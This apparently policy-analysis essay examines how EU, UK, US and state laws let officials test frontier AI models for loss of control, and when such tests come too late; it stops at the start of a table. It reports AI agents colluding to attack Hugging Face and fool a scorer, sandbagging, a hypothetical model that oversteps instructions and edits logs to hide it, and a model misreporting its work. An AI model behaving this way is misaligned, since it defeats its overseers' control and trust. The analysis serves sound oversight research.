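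The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has put more emphasis on international agreement. At the United Nations in September he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety and called for a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

A British law could require companies to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain, and could let officials delay a launch there after a bad result. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. Parliament also could not easily compel an American company to hand over a model that the US government had told it to keep in the United States.

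## Which binding laws already name loss of control?

The European Union and California both have laws in force that deal with loss of control, and both leave most of the testing to developers. Since 2 August 2026, EU officials have also had the power to test models themselves, but probably only after the developer has released them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, name three frameworks that address loss of control: California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Only SB 53 is a statute. Congress has not passed the bill, and signing the Code is voluntary, though the Code is based on a binding law, the AI Act.

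### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold Biden set in 2023. The European Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria such as their abilities, number of users and access to tools.

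Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks arising from the models' development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

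The EU AI Act mentions loss of control in Recital 110 but not in Article 55. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" beside intentional misuse, and also lists models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals are introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

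### The Code of Practice

A developer can meet its Article 55 duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer that doesn't follow it must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a developer can't leave a model that resists correction out of its assessment merely because the model has hurt nobody.

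Signatories must finish a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Both the company's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model, and both must have enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. Testers must try to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. They must also do some open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. The UK AI Security Institute calls finding such behaviour an unsolved technical problem, so a company can comply without finding any.

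The Code is less firm about propensity. Signatories must test a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are things like the tools and access the model has. Because of the "and/or", a company could argue that it need only find out whether a model could evade oversight, not how likely it is to do so. A company must also define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. It could therefore set its limit for loss of control at a certain score on self-replication tasks, without limiting how often the model tries to avoid being shut down.

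The company decides what level of risk is acceptable and judges its own model against that level, though it has to justify the level and leave a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem. That is a stronger consequence than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill attaches to a bad result.

Two exceptions let a company do without outside evaluators. One applies when the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The other applies when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise it. A company can meet this last condition without ever measuring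 how often the new model ignores instructions.

The company describes all this in a report to the Commission's AI Office. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, five random samples have only about a 5 percent chance of including a bad one. The company must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. Officials therefore don't have to rely on the five random samples alone, but they still depend on the company to recognise which runs matter.

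The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore first read the results on launch day.

### The Commission's power to test a model

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. Officials can demand documents, then test the model, and finally request changes to it or its removal from the market.

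Article 92 of the Act allows testing on two grounds. The AI Office may test a model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if the documents are not enough to tell. It may also test to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Recital 110 lists problems of control among those risks, so officials could test a model for deception or disobedience under the second ground without a new law.

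The European Commission prepared for these powers by adopting rules on how to use them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), of 20 July, lets officials demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. They may inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model, and may have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. EU officials can therefore legally require the deep access that METR wants for tests of hidden misbehaviour, while British and American officials have to ask for it.

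The Commission can also make a developer turn off any logging that would record the tests, which helps keep the scenarios out of the next model's training. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, but must first consider whether they have had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. That could complicate the choice of evaluators, since Apollo Research and METR have both worked with OpenAI.

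Officials need staff as well as access. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They worried that nobody in the office had the job of following frontier developments. Their example was the UK AI Security Institute, which pays far more than government usually does. The comparison is a little odd, because the British institute has the specialists but no regulation to enforce.

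### Before release or after?

Article 92 does not specify whether officials may test a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On that reading, officials can't demand access to a finished model before its launch, although the developer must have tested it by then.

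The July regulation may let the Commission stop a launch. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". However, the Act defines placing a model on the market as *first* making it available, which implies that a company keeps making a model available for as long as it supplies it. The clause may therefore be mainly about models already on sale.

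The Commission can use interim measures only if it has evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A model's resistance to being shut down would not alone be a breach, but a company that released such a model without assessing and reducing the risk would probably have broken the Act.

A model may also count as on the market without a public launch. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this happens when a developer builds the model into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer that used a frontier model in its own European offices might therefore already fall under the Act. It is much less clear that use in a San Francisco laboratory would count, since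 the Act concerns the EU market. A model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, would probably fall outside the Act too.

Most likely, then, a company will test its model, release it and send in the report, and officials will test the model themselves only if something in the report or elsewhere worries them. Customers would already be using the model by then, but officials would have the power to act.

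### What can follow a bad result in Europe

If the Commission's test raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding.

A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Refusing to give officials access to a model for testing carries the same maximum.

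Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Interim measures can come before any of this, so an urgent case need not wait until the fine is settled.

### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

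*California SB 53* (2025) includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, when a model contributes by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", giving expert-level help with weapons, or carrying out unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes. Obernolte and Trahan later used almost the same definition, with the same thresholds, in their federal FRONTIER Act.

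California's statute requires both the deaths and the evasion of control. Some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, present them as if either were enough. A model that escaped its developer's control but couldn't plausibly cause harm on that scale would pose no catastrophic risk under California law, though it would fit the European definition of loss of control.

California's definition includes risks from the development, storage or use of a model as well as its deployment, so it covers models that a company has not released. The European definition of a general-purpose model seems to exclude such models.

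Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the statute as requiring the framework to cover "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. Because the thresholds concern capabilities, a company could report whether a model can evade the company's control without reporting how often the model tries.

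*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a division of labour in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. The argument for this is that companies have most of the expertise, and that lawmakers who set detailed rules now may choose the wrong ones. The disclosures would give lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

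SB 53's weakness is that officials see mostly what companies have looked for. The law does not have the state test models before launch, so if a company never tests whether its agents attack outsiders, the state has no test of its own. Ziosi and the other contributors say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

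### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois adds a duty to undergo audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may have nothing to check on deception if the company promised no test for it. Some of the federal bills would override parts of these state laws.

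On 10 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul also launched the country's first state-run program for testing AI models, at the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. They will test advanced systems, study their risks and give public officials evidence for decisions.

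The center can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't examine an unreleased model. The RAISE Act will make companies disclose more, but it will not give the center early access.

This limit hampers misuse testing more than the study of uninstructed behaviour in the versions people use, because misuse testing needs versions without safeguards, which companies don't sell. A university center with a lot of computing power could study uninstructed behaviour well, but only after release and without the developer's training records or any hidden reasoning.

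### Naming the hazard, requiring tests and letting officials test

Biden's 2023 executive order named loss of control but didn't require anyone to test for it. Naming a risk in law still helps, because a company can't easily claim later that the risk was outside the law's scope.

A law can also make the developer test for loss of control, as the AI Act does through the Code of Practice. California's law comes close by requiring large developers to say how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe by evading control. The quality of such testing depends on the company, which chooses the scenarios and has a commercial interest in a good result. The EU's requirement for outside evaluators only partly solves this problem, because the company normally picks the evaluators.

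Officials need a separate legal power to run tests themselves, and a law can grant it without naming loss of control in its articles. Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions only systemic risks, but the Commission could use it to test whether a model on the European market deceives its operators. California's SB 53 names loss of control but does not let state officials order such a test.

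## Can testing powers justified by misuse be used to test for loss of control?

Testing powers justified by misuse can be used for only some tests of loss of control. Officials with the power to test a model's hacking skill can reasonably check whether it hides that skill, and whether it attacks anyone unasked during the test. The same power gives them little basis for examining a model that hacks badly but misleads its operators. Under a voluntary agreement, they can examine anything the developer accepts, whatever reason they gave for wanting access.

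### The argument that hacking tests are enough

Someone who thinks the existing powers are enough could argue as follows:

1. Officials may examine a model's cyber capability.
2. A model that breaks into a computer without being told to shows cyber capability.
3. Tests of cyber capability therefore already cover models that hack on their own initiative.

The claim about officials' powers is correct but incomplete. Executive Order 14409 directs the NSA to assess "advanced cyber capabilities", and both CAISI and UK AISI test models' hacking abilities. But developers in the US and UK can refuse access, so officials may examine these abilities only when a developer lets them.

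Uninstructed hacking also shows capability, because a model can't break into a computer without the skill to do it. But a test of hacking skill doesn't show whether a model would hack without instructions. In a typical hacking test the tester orders the attack, so nothing the model does to the target is uninstructed. The test measures a skill that a disobedient model could use, but it exposes disobedience only if the model goes beyond its target, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026, and somebody notices.

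Officials could instead give the model an ordinary job and watch whether it hacks anything. If they have the power to test only for capability, the developer could object that this test measures it poorly, because a model shows less of its hacking skill when nobody asks it to hack.

Officials would have two good arguments for using these powers to test for loss of control. A capability score means little if the model held back on purpose, so a power to measure hacking skill should include checking for sandbagging. Testers also need to know whether an agent is likely to attack outsiders before giving it the tools and network access that a realistic hacking test requires. After the July incident, a government laboratory could hardly claim to run such tests responsibly without checking for this first.

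Both answers depend on the connection with hacking, so they wouldn't justify checking whether an agent that handles a company's invoices pays the wrong people and then alters the accounts. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that such cases are different because an agent can have legitimate access to a tool without having permission for every use of it. A purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one anyway, it has exceeded its authority without breaking into anything.

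### Two imaginary models

Suppose a government sets its cyber threshold at completing a simulated network attack in half of all attempts. Model A, when told to attack, succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. In 3,000 ordinary jobs unrelated to hacking, it never goes beyond its instructions. Model B succeeds in one attempt out of ten. In 60 of its 3,000 ordinary jobs, it goes beyond its instructions, for example by opening files its operator told it to leave alone, and then edits the log to hide what it did.

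The hacking test flags Model A and passes Model B. That is the right result for misuse, since Model A would help a criminal much more, but the wrong one for controllability. If each model did 100,000 jobs a day, Model B would overstep about 2,000 times. Model A never overstepped in testing, which by the 3/*n* rule is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 100 oversteps a day.

If Model B edited a log during a hacking test, staff might even misread this as a sign of skill, because competent attackers hide their tracks.

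One could reply that Model B is too weak to matter, following METR's view that models' limited capability currently offers more protection than their alignment. Model B probably couldn't hold out for long against operators trying to shut it down. But its developer will presumably build a successor, and the best models went from barely completing beginner-level cyber tasks to taking over whole simulated networks in about two years. If the successor had Model A's skill and Model B's habits, it would meet the threshold on skill alone, and officials would have missed the chance to study those habits while they were less dangerous.

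The main regimes would treat the two models as follows:

- **Executive Order 14409:** The NSA would designate Model A a covered frontier model but not Model B, so the voluntary framework would offer early access only to the model that follows its instructions.
- **CAISSI's agreements:** Staff could test both models if the developers agreed, but the center's focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks would direct them to Model A.
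- **UK AISI:** Staff could test both models if the developers agreed, and the institute's simulations of sabotage and out-of-scope attacks would give them a fair chance of catching Model B.
- **The EU's AI Act:** Once the models were on the European market, the Commission could investigate both, provided each counted as a model with systemic risk, because that term covers problems of control as well as hacking.
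- **California's SB 53:** The developers would test both models themselves, and Model B's concealment would matter legally only if it could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe.

Whether the European rules cover a model depends more on the computing used to train it than on its hacking skill, so Model B's poor cyber score wouldn't exempt it. In the United States, the NSA's cyber threshold would exclude it.

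### What the wording of a power allows

The executive order names one hazard, cyber capability. The American AI Security Act adds chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Neither the order nor the act lists concealment from an operator as a hazard.

CAISI's remit is looser, since NIST introduces the cyber, biological and chemical risks with "such as". NIST's 2024 announcement of the TRAINS Taskforce had an even more open list, which ran from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities and ended with "and more".

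A bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would put similar language into law. It would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation and have it evaluate "risks that such systems may pose to national security or economic security", *including* cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center's director could also evaluate any AI system he or she considered relevant. The evaluations would depend on voluntary agreements, and the center would have no power to regulate.

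Whether that wording covers Model B depends on how a court would read the list. The word "including" normally introduces examples. However, American judges also use a rule called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), which limits general words next to a list to things that resemble the listed items. A developer could argue that every listed threat involves a hostile person with a weapon, so a model that misleads its operator is a different kind of threat. Officials could argue that the items are all ways an AI system might endanger the country, and that the bill refers to risks the *systems* pose. They could add that another clause directs the center to reduce the "risk of misuse", which suggests Congress would have written "misuse" in the evaluation clause if it had meant only that.

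The Supreme Court took the narrow approach in 2021, when it ruled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ban on many evictions, which was meant to slow the spread of Covid-19. The law let the agency order fumigation, pest extermination and similar steps, as well as "other measures" it judged necessary. The Court decided that "other measures" probably covered only steps that, like those listed, were directly related to stopping disease, and the ban ended.

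### How American courts treat an agency's own reading

Until 2024, officials would have had an advantage in such a dispute. Under a 1984 decision, *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overturned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may consider an agency's view but don't have to adopt it, even if it is reasonable.

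If Congress told a testing center to examine "national security risks", the center couldn't settle the matter by announcing that the phrase covers models that resist correction. It could cite the October 2026 guidance on control incidents, which the NSA helped write and which treats uninstructed behaviour as a security problem. But judges give more weight to a view that an agency has held consistently, and NIST's draft guidance of January 2025 covered only the risk that people will "deliberately" misuse models.

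Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can avoid this by expressly giving an agency the job of defining a term. Judges should then respect that choice and check mainly whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. The AI Security and Innovation Act gives the center's director this job for the systems the center would examine. The director would have 180 days to publish a definition of "covered frontier system", based on capabilities and other requirements, and could update it later. The definition could include Model B, but the Act doesn't expressly let the director decide which risks count.

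The *major questions doctrine* is a further obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had read an old law as allowing it to push electricity generation away from coal.

Adding a deception test to a review that a developer must undergo anyway would probably not raise a major question, because the extra cost is small. Blocking the release of a leading model because of the result might well raise one, since a company could lose billions of dollars and the government would be relying on a general phrase about security to control a new industry. That phrase could therefore be too vague to support a ban even if it is clear enough to support the test.

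The American AI Security Act could produce such a dispute. Suppose the NSA reviews Model B for hacking skill, notices the edited logs and recommends that the developer retrain the model before release. The bill generally makes the NSA's recommendations a condition of deployment. The developer could argue that Congress let the NSA recommend fixes only for the listed dangers, and would have a good chance of winning. It might lose if it could not release the model during the case, or if the judges were reluctant to second-guess the NSA on security.

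These doctrines matter less in the current American system. The White House order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company couldn't win by showing only that the NSA had tested for something the order doesn't mention. It would need to show that officials had broken some other law, or it could stop cooperating.

### What consent allows

A voluntary agreement avoids most of these problems because the testing isn't compulsory. If a company invites officials to test a model for sabotage, the officials don't have to show that sabotage is a form of misuse. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 this way, without any law on AI testing.

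Some limits remain even when a company consents to testing. US federal agencies may spend money only for the purposes Congress approved, and a minister or cabinet secretary can tell staff what to work on. The agreement with the company may also restrict what testers do with the model, so a company could allow hacking tests and forbid all others.

A company that suspected it had built Model B would have a commercial reason to refuse deception tests. Companies with well-behaved models could agree to them at little risk, so officials would see the good results and miss some of the worst ones. Companies have sometimes agreed to tests that embarrassed them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but a government can't count on it.

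A test that a company consents to may also change nothing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's suspended models days before it went offline in June 2026, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision to suspend it. Transformer attributes that decision mainly to a struggle among presidential advisers, officials and business leaders. Establishing CAISI in law would partly protect it from such struggles, but the AI Security and Innovation Act would still not require anyone to act on its findings.

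### The case for a closed list

Congress could limit compulsory tests to a few named hazards, as Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill does. His earlier response to Trump's order, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), calls for developers to share models that show "dangerous capabilities", such as hacking and new biological weapons.

One argument for a closed list is that officials can measure what is on it. But Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that loss of control has no accepted measurement. A company facing a fine or a delay is entitled to know which tests it has to pass. Taylor also wants tests whose results outsiders can interpret, and such a test is easier to write for a defined skill than for "national security".

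Difficulty of measurement is a weak reason to leave loss of control off the usual lists, because some items already on them are also hard to measure. Biological weapons appear on nearly every list, yet the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive.

The second argument is that an agency limited to a few kinds of harm has fewer excuses to interfere with a company it dislikes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Saif Khan (of the Institute for Progress, a think tank) and colleagues want the government to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

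However, their criteria don't lead to the misuse list. They worry mainly about AI systems that automate AI research, which Gottheimer's list omits. Loss of control is also a clear example of a serious harm that might be irreversible.

A short list of hazards also does little to restrain an agency that works in secret. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability, yet Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the order's unpublished framework violates the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as a licensing system. The article calls on the government to publish its criteria and its definition of a covered model. Publishing this information, allowing appeals and having an independent body check the NSA's judgements would restrain officials more than removing one hazard from their list.

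Supporters can also say that a short list makes agreement easier. Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Lawler, a Republican, could agree on compulsory review without first settling what deception by an AI system means. But Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, agreed on a very long list, and their Senate bill mentions risks to civil liberties and labour markets as well as to security. Congress has passed neither bill, so it's hard to say that the length of the list has made the difference.

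### The case for an open remit

Congress could instead let the testing agency look for any serious danger. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that independent researchers should examine the full range of public concerns, including data privacy and the reliability of information, as well as national security. She would give the work to a network of university and nonprofit institutes whose computing resources and funding don't depend on the industry.

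The best reason to give testers an open remit is that lawmakers will fail to predict some hazards. Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, and another agent left files that later agents found and used. A list of hazards written in 2023 might have included cyberattacks but still excluded both cases, because nobody had ordered the agents to do these things.

The objection to an open remit is that it lets whoever runs the agency choose what to test. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. With an unlimited remit, an administration could direct CAISI to rate American models' politics and could compel their developers to cooperate. Hatheway's independent institutes would reduce this danger, but they couldn't force a company to hand over an unreleased model unless a law gave them that power too.

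An open remit can also lead to too little testing, because it doesn't require officials to test for anything in particular. The words "such as" in CAISI's remit have allowed it to study deception since 2025, but no published evaluation shows that it has. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the AI industry, points out that the government's secrecy stops the public from judging whether the benchmarks are relevant.

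### Naming control, or letting an agency extend the list

Congress could keep the list and add loss of control to it. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted suitable wording in June 2026, though for another purpose. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain security risks. Companies could also agree with each other to delay a model after notifying the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. The amendment would not give officials the power to test models.

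Latta's list of risks includes weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A separate item covers AI that substantially reduces the ability of people with authority over it to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain, restrict access to, disable, or terminate" it, including through deceptive or evasive activity. This risk can arise during training and testing as well as after release.

Model B would probably fit this definition, because it edits the logs its operator relies on. A chatbot that writes 600 words instead of 500 would not, although it would count as a loss-of-control scenario under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Latta's wording also has no 50-death threshold, so officials could act on a warning sign. Judges would still have to decide what "substantially" means. For example, if Model B hid its actions in 2 percent of jobs, its developer would say its operators could monitor the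 other 98 percent.

Adding loss of control to the list wouldn't cover hazards no one has foreseen, so Congress could also let the agency add hazards itself. Biden's 2024 memorandum did this informally when it told US AISI to cover "other risks as appropriate". After *Loper Bright*, a law would do better to state plainly that the agency may add to the list, and how. The law could require the agency to publish its evidence and invite comments, and could make each addition expire after a few years unless Congress confirmed it. The AI Security and Innovation Act has a similar expiry date, five years after enactment, but it applies to the whole center.

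The evidence could come from incident reports. The article in Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record of an agent's task, its tools, what it did beyond the task, how anyone found out and whom it affected. The record would separate observations from guesses about the agent's aims. If several companies reported the same unfamiliar behaviour, an agency would have a reason to test for it that a court could examine.

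Fist and colleagues would presumably worry that an agency with this power would keep extending its own reach. The expiry dates help with that, as does separating the power to test from the power to stop a release, because a mistaken ban could make a company lose a product, while a mistaken test would only take up some of its time and staff. Congress could therefore let the agency extend the list for testing, but decide for itself which hazards can delay a launch. Officials might then find Model B's edited logs and publish their findings without yet having the power to keep the model off the market.

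Such a law would still need money and staff. The House bill authorises $20 million a year for the center, twice its present appropriation but far less than its British counterpart receives. An agency on that budget will have to leave out some of the hazards on even a short list, so a law that names loss of control should also require the agency to test for it.

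## Is a test before release too late for loss of control?

A test just before release comes too late for anything a model does while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house. In 2026, AI agents misbehaved at all three stages. A law that required officials to test for loss of control could therefore still have them test too late. Several developers have begun to let outsiders examine models earlier, and OpenAI now reviews the safety of its training runs, but these arrangements are voluntary.

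### The timing argument

A criminal can't ask a model for help without access to it, and outsiders usually get access at release. A test before release can therefore come before most of the harm from misuse. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the people who use them.

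METR named three dangers that arise before release. Thieves might steal a model's weights, employees might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals its developer never intended, during internal use or even training. METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely and put more effort into monitoring and security. It still thought tests before release were probably necessary, but not sufficient on their own.

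Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Inside the company, a model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers would get, and staff may use it to do AI research. They worried, among other things, that a company might unknowingly give this research to a model that covertly pursues its own goals and gains access and resources through the work. They recommended testing for such scheming before internal use and sharing the results with government agencies. They also expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves for competitive reasons, and tests before release would not cover models that are never released.

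A model could misbehave many times inside a company before its launch. In OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks, about 1 in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour. If a company's staff gave such a model a million tasks before launch, the same rate would produce roughly 600 flagged runs. Monitoring might stop many of them, but the agents would be working with the company's own code and models.

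Governments see little of how developers use their own models before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concluded in January 2026 that legal duties still applied mainly when a company released a system to outsiders. California's SB 53, which also covers a developer's own use of its models, is a partial exception. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with Californian and European law, covers models it has released, but covers internal use only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model might get around its overseers.

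METR has since tried a test of the kind it wanted. According to Wiblin's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview about the work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil version of Claude, trying to work out how to start a rogue AI deployment there without getting caught.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn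 how the scorer worked. It also found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after working with American officials, so any government test before that launch did not prevent the attack two days later. Sol's unusually frequent cheating in METR's test in June had been a warning, but a tester who ran agents one at a time would not have seen hundreds of them cooperate. The internal model would not have faced a release test unless OpenAI had decided to release it.

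The three break-ins by Anthropic's models at real organisations also happened during the company's own cyber tests. A government test of the models would not have found the misconfiguration that let them reach the internet. It might have shown that a model was willing to attack outsiders, as UK AISI's runs in July did for Mythos 5, but only with the right scenario. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 500 runs would have had only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

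No test at release could have caught the failure that stopped OpenAI's training in September, because the model involved was still in training. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. The query sounds fairly harmless. But OpenAI had been tightening its network restrictions since the Hugging Face attack and still missed the gap, so a government inspector might well have missed it too.

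Tests can also miss failures that appear only in daily use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused its staff's access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

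Testing before release did work for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned launch in September after internal tests found that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation protected customers, but it could not undo anything the model had already done inside the company.

These cases are part of a longer list. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

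### Government access before internal use

One remedy is for the government to test a model before the developer's staff start using it. Executive Order 14409 doesn't do this, because it sets the timing of voluntary government access relative to the model's release to trusted partners.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would apply earlier in a model's development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that state agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests.

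Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to improve future ones. This would address the scenario in Stix and colleagues' paper by giving testers time to look for scheming before the model could influence its successors.

Anthropic has committed to less than Amodei wants the law to require. It has begun assessing the risks of training and internal use, and plans to try a 14-day wait. It also postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with progress by January.

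A check before internal deployment would still come too late for some of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's September failure happened during training, and companies may run evaluations like the one in July before staff use a model for ordinary work. To cover those stages, officials would have to inspect the developer's training and testing environment as well as the finished model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

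Outside evaluators who work inside a company can watch those earlier stages. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training and talk to staff directly. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would offer "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, whose terms are narrower. The main arrangements are:

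| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
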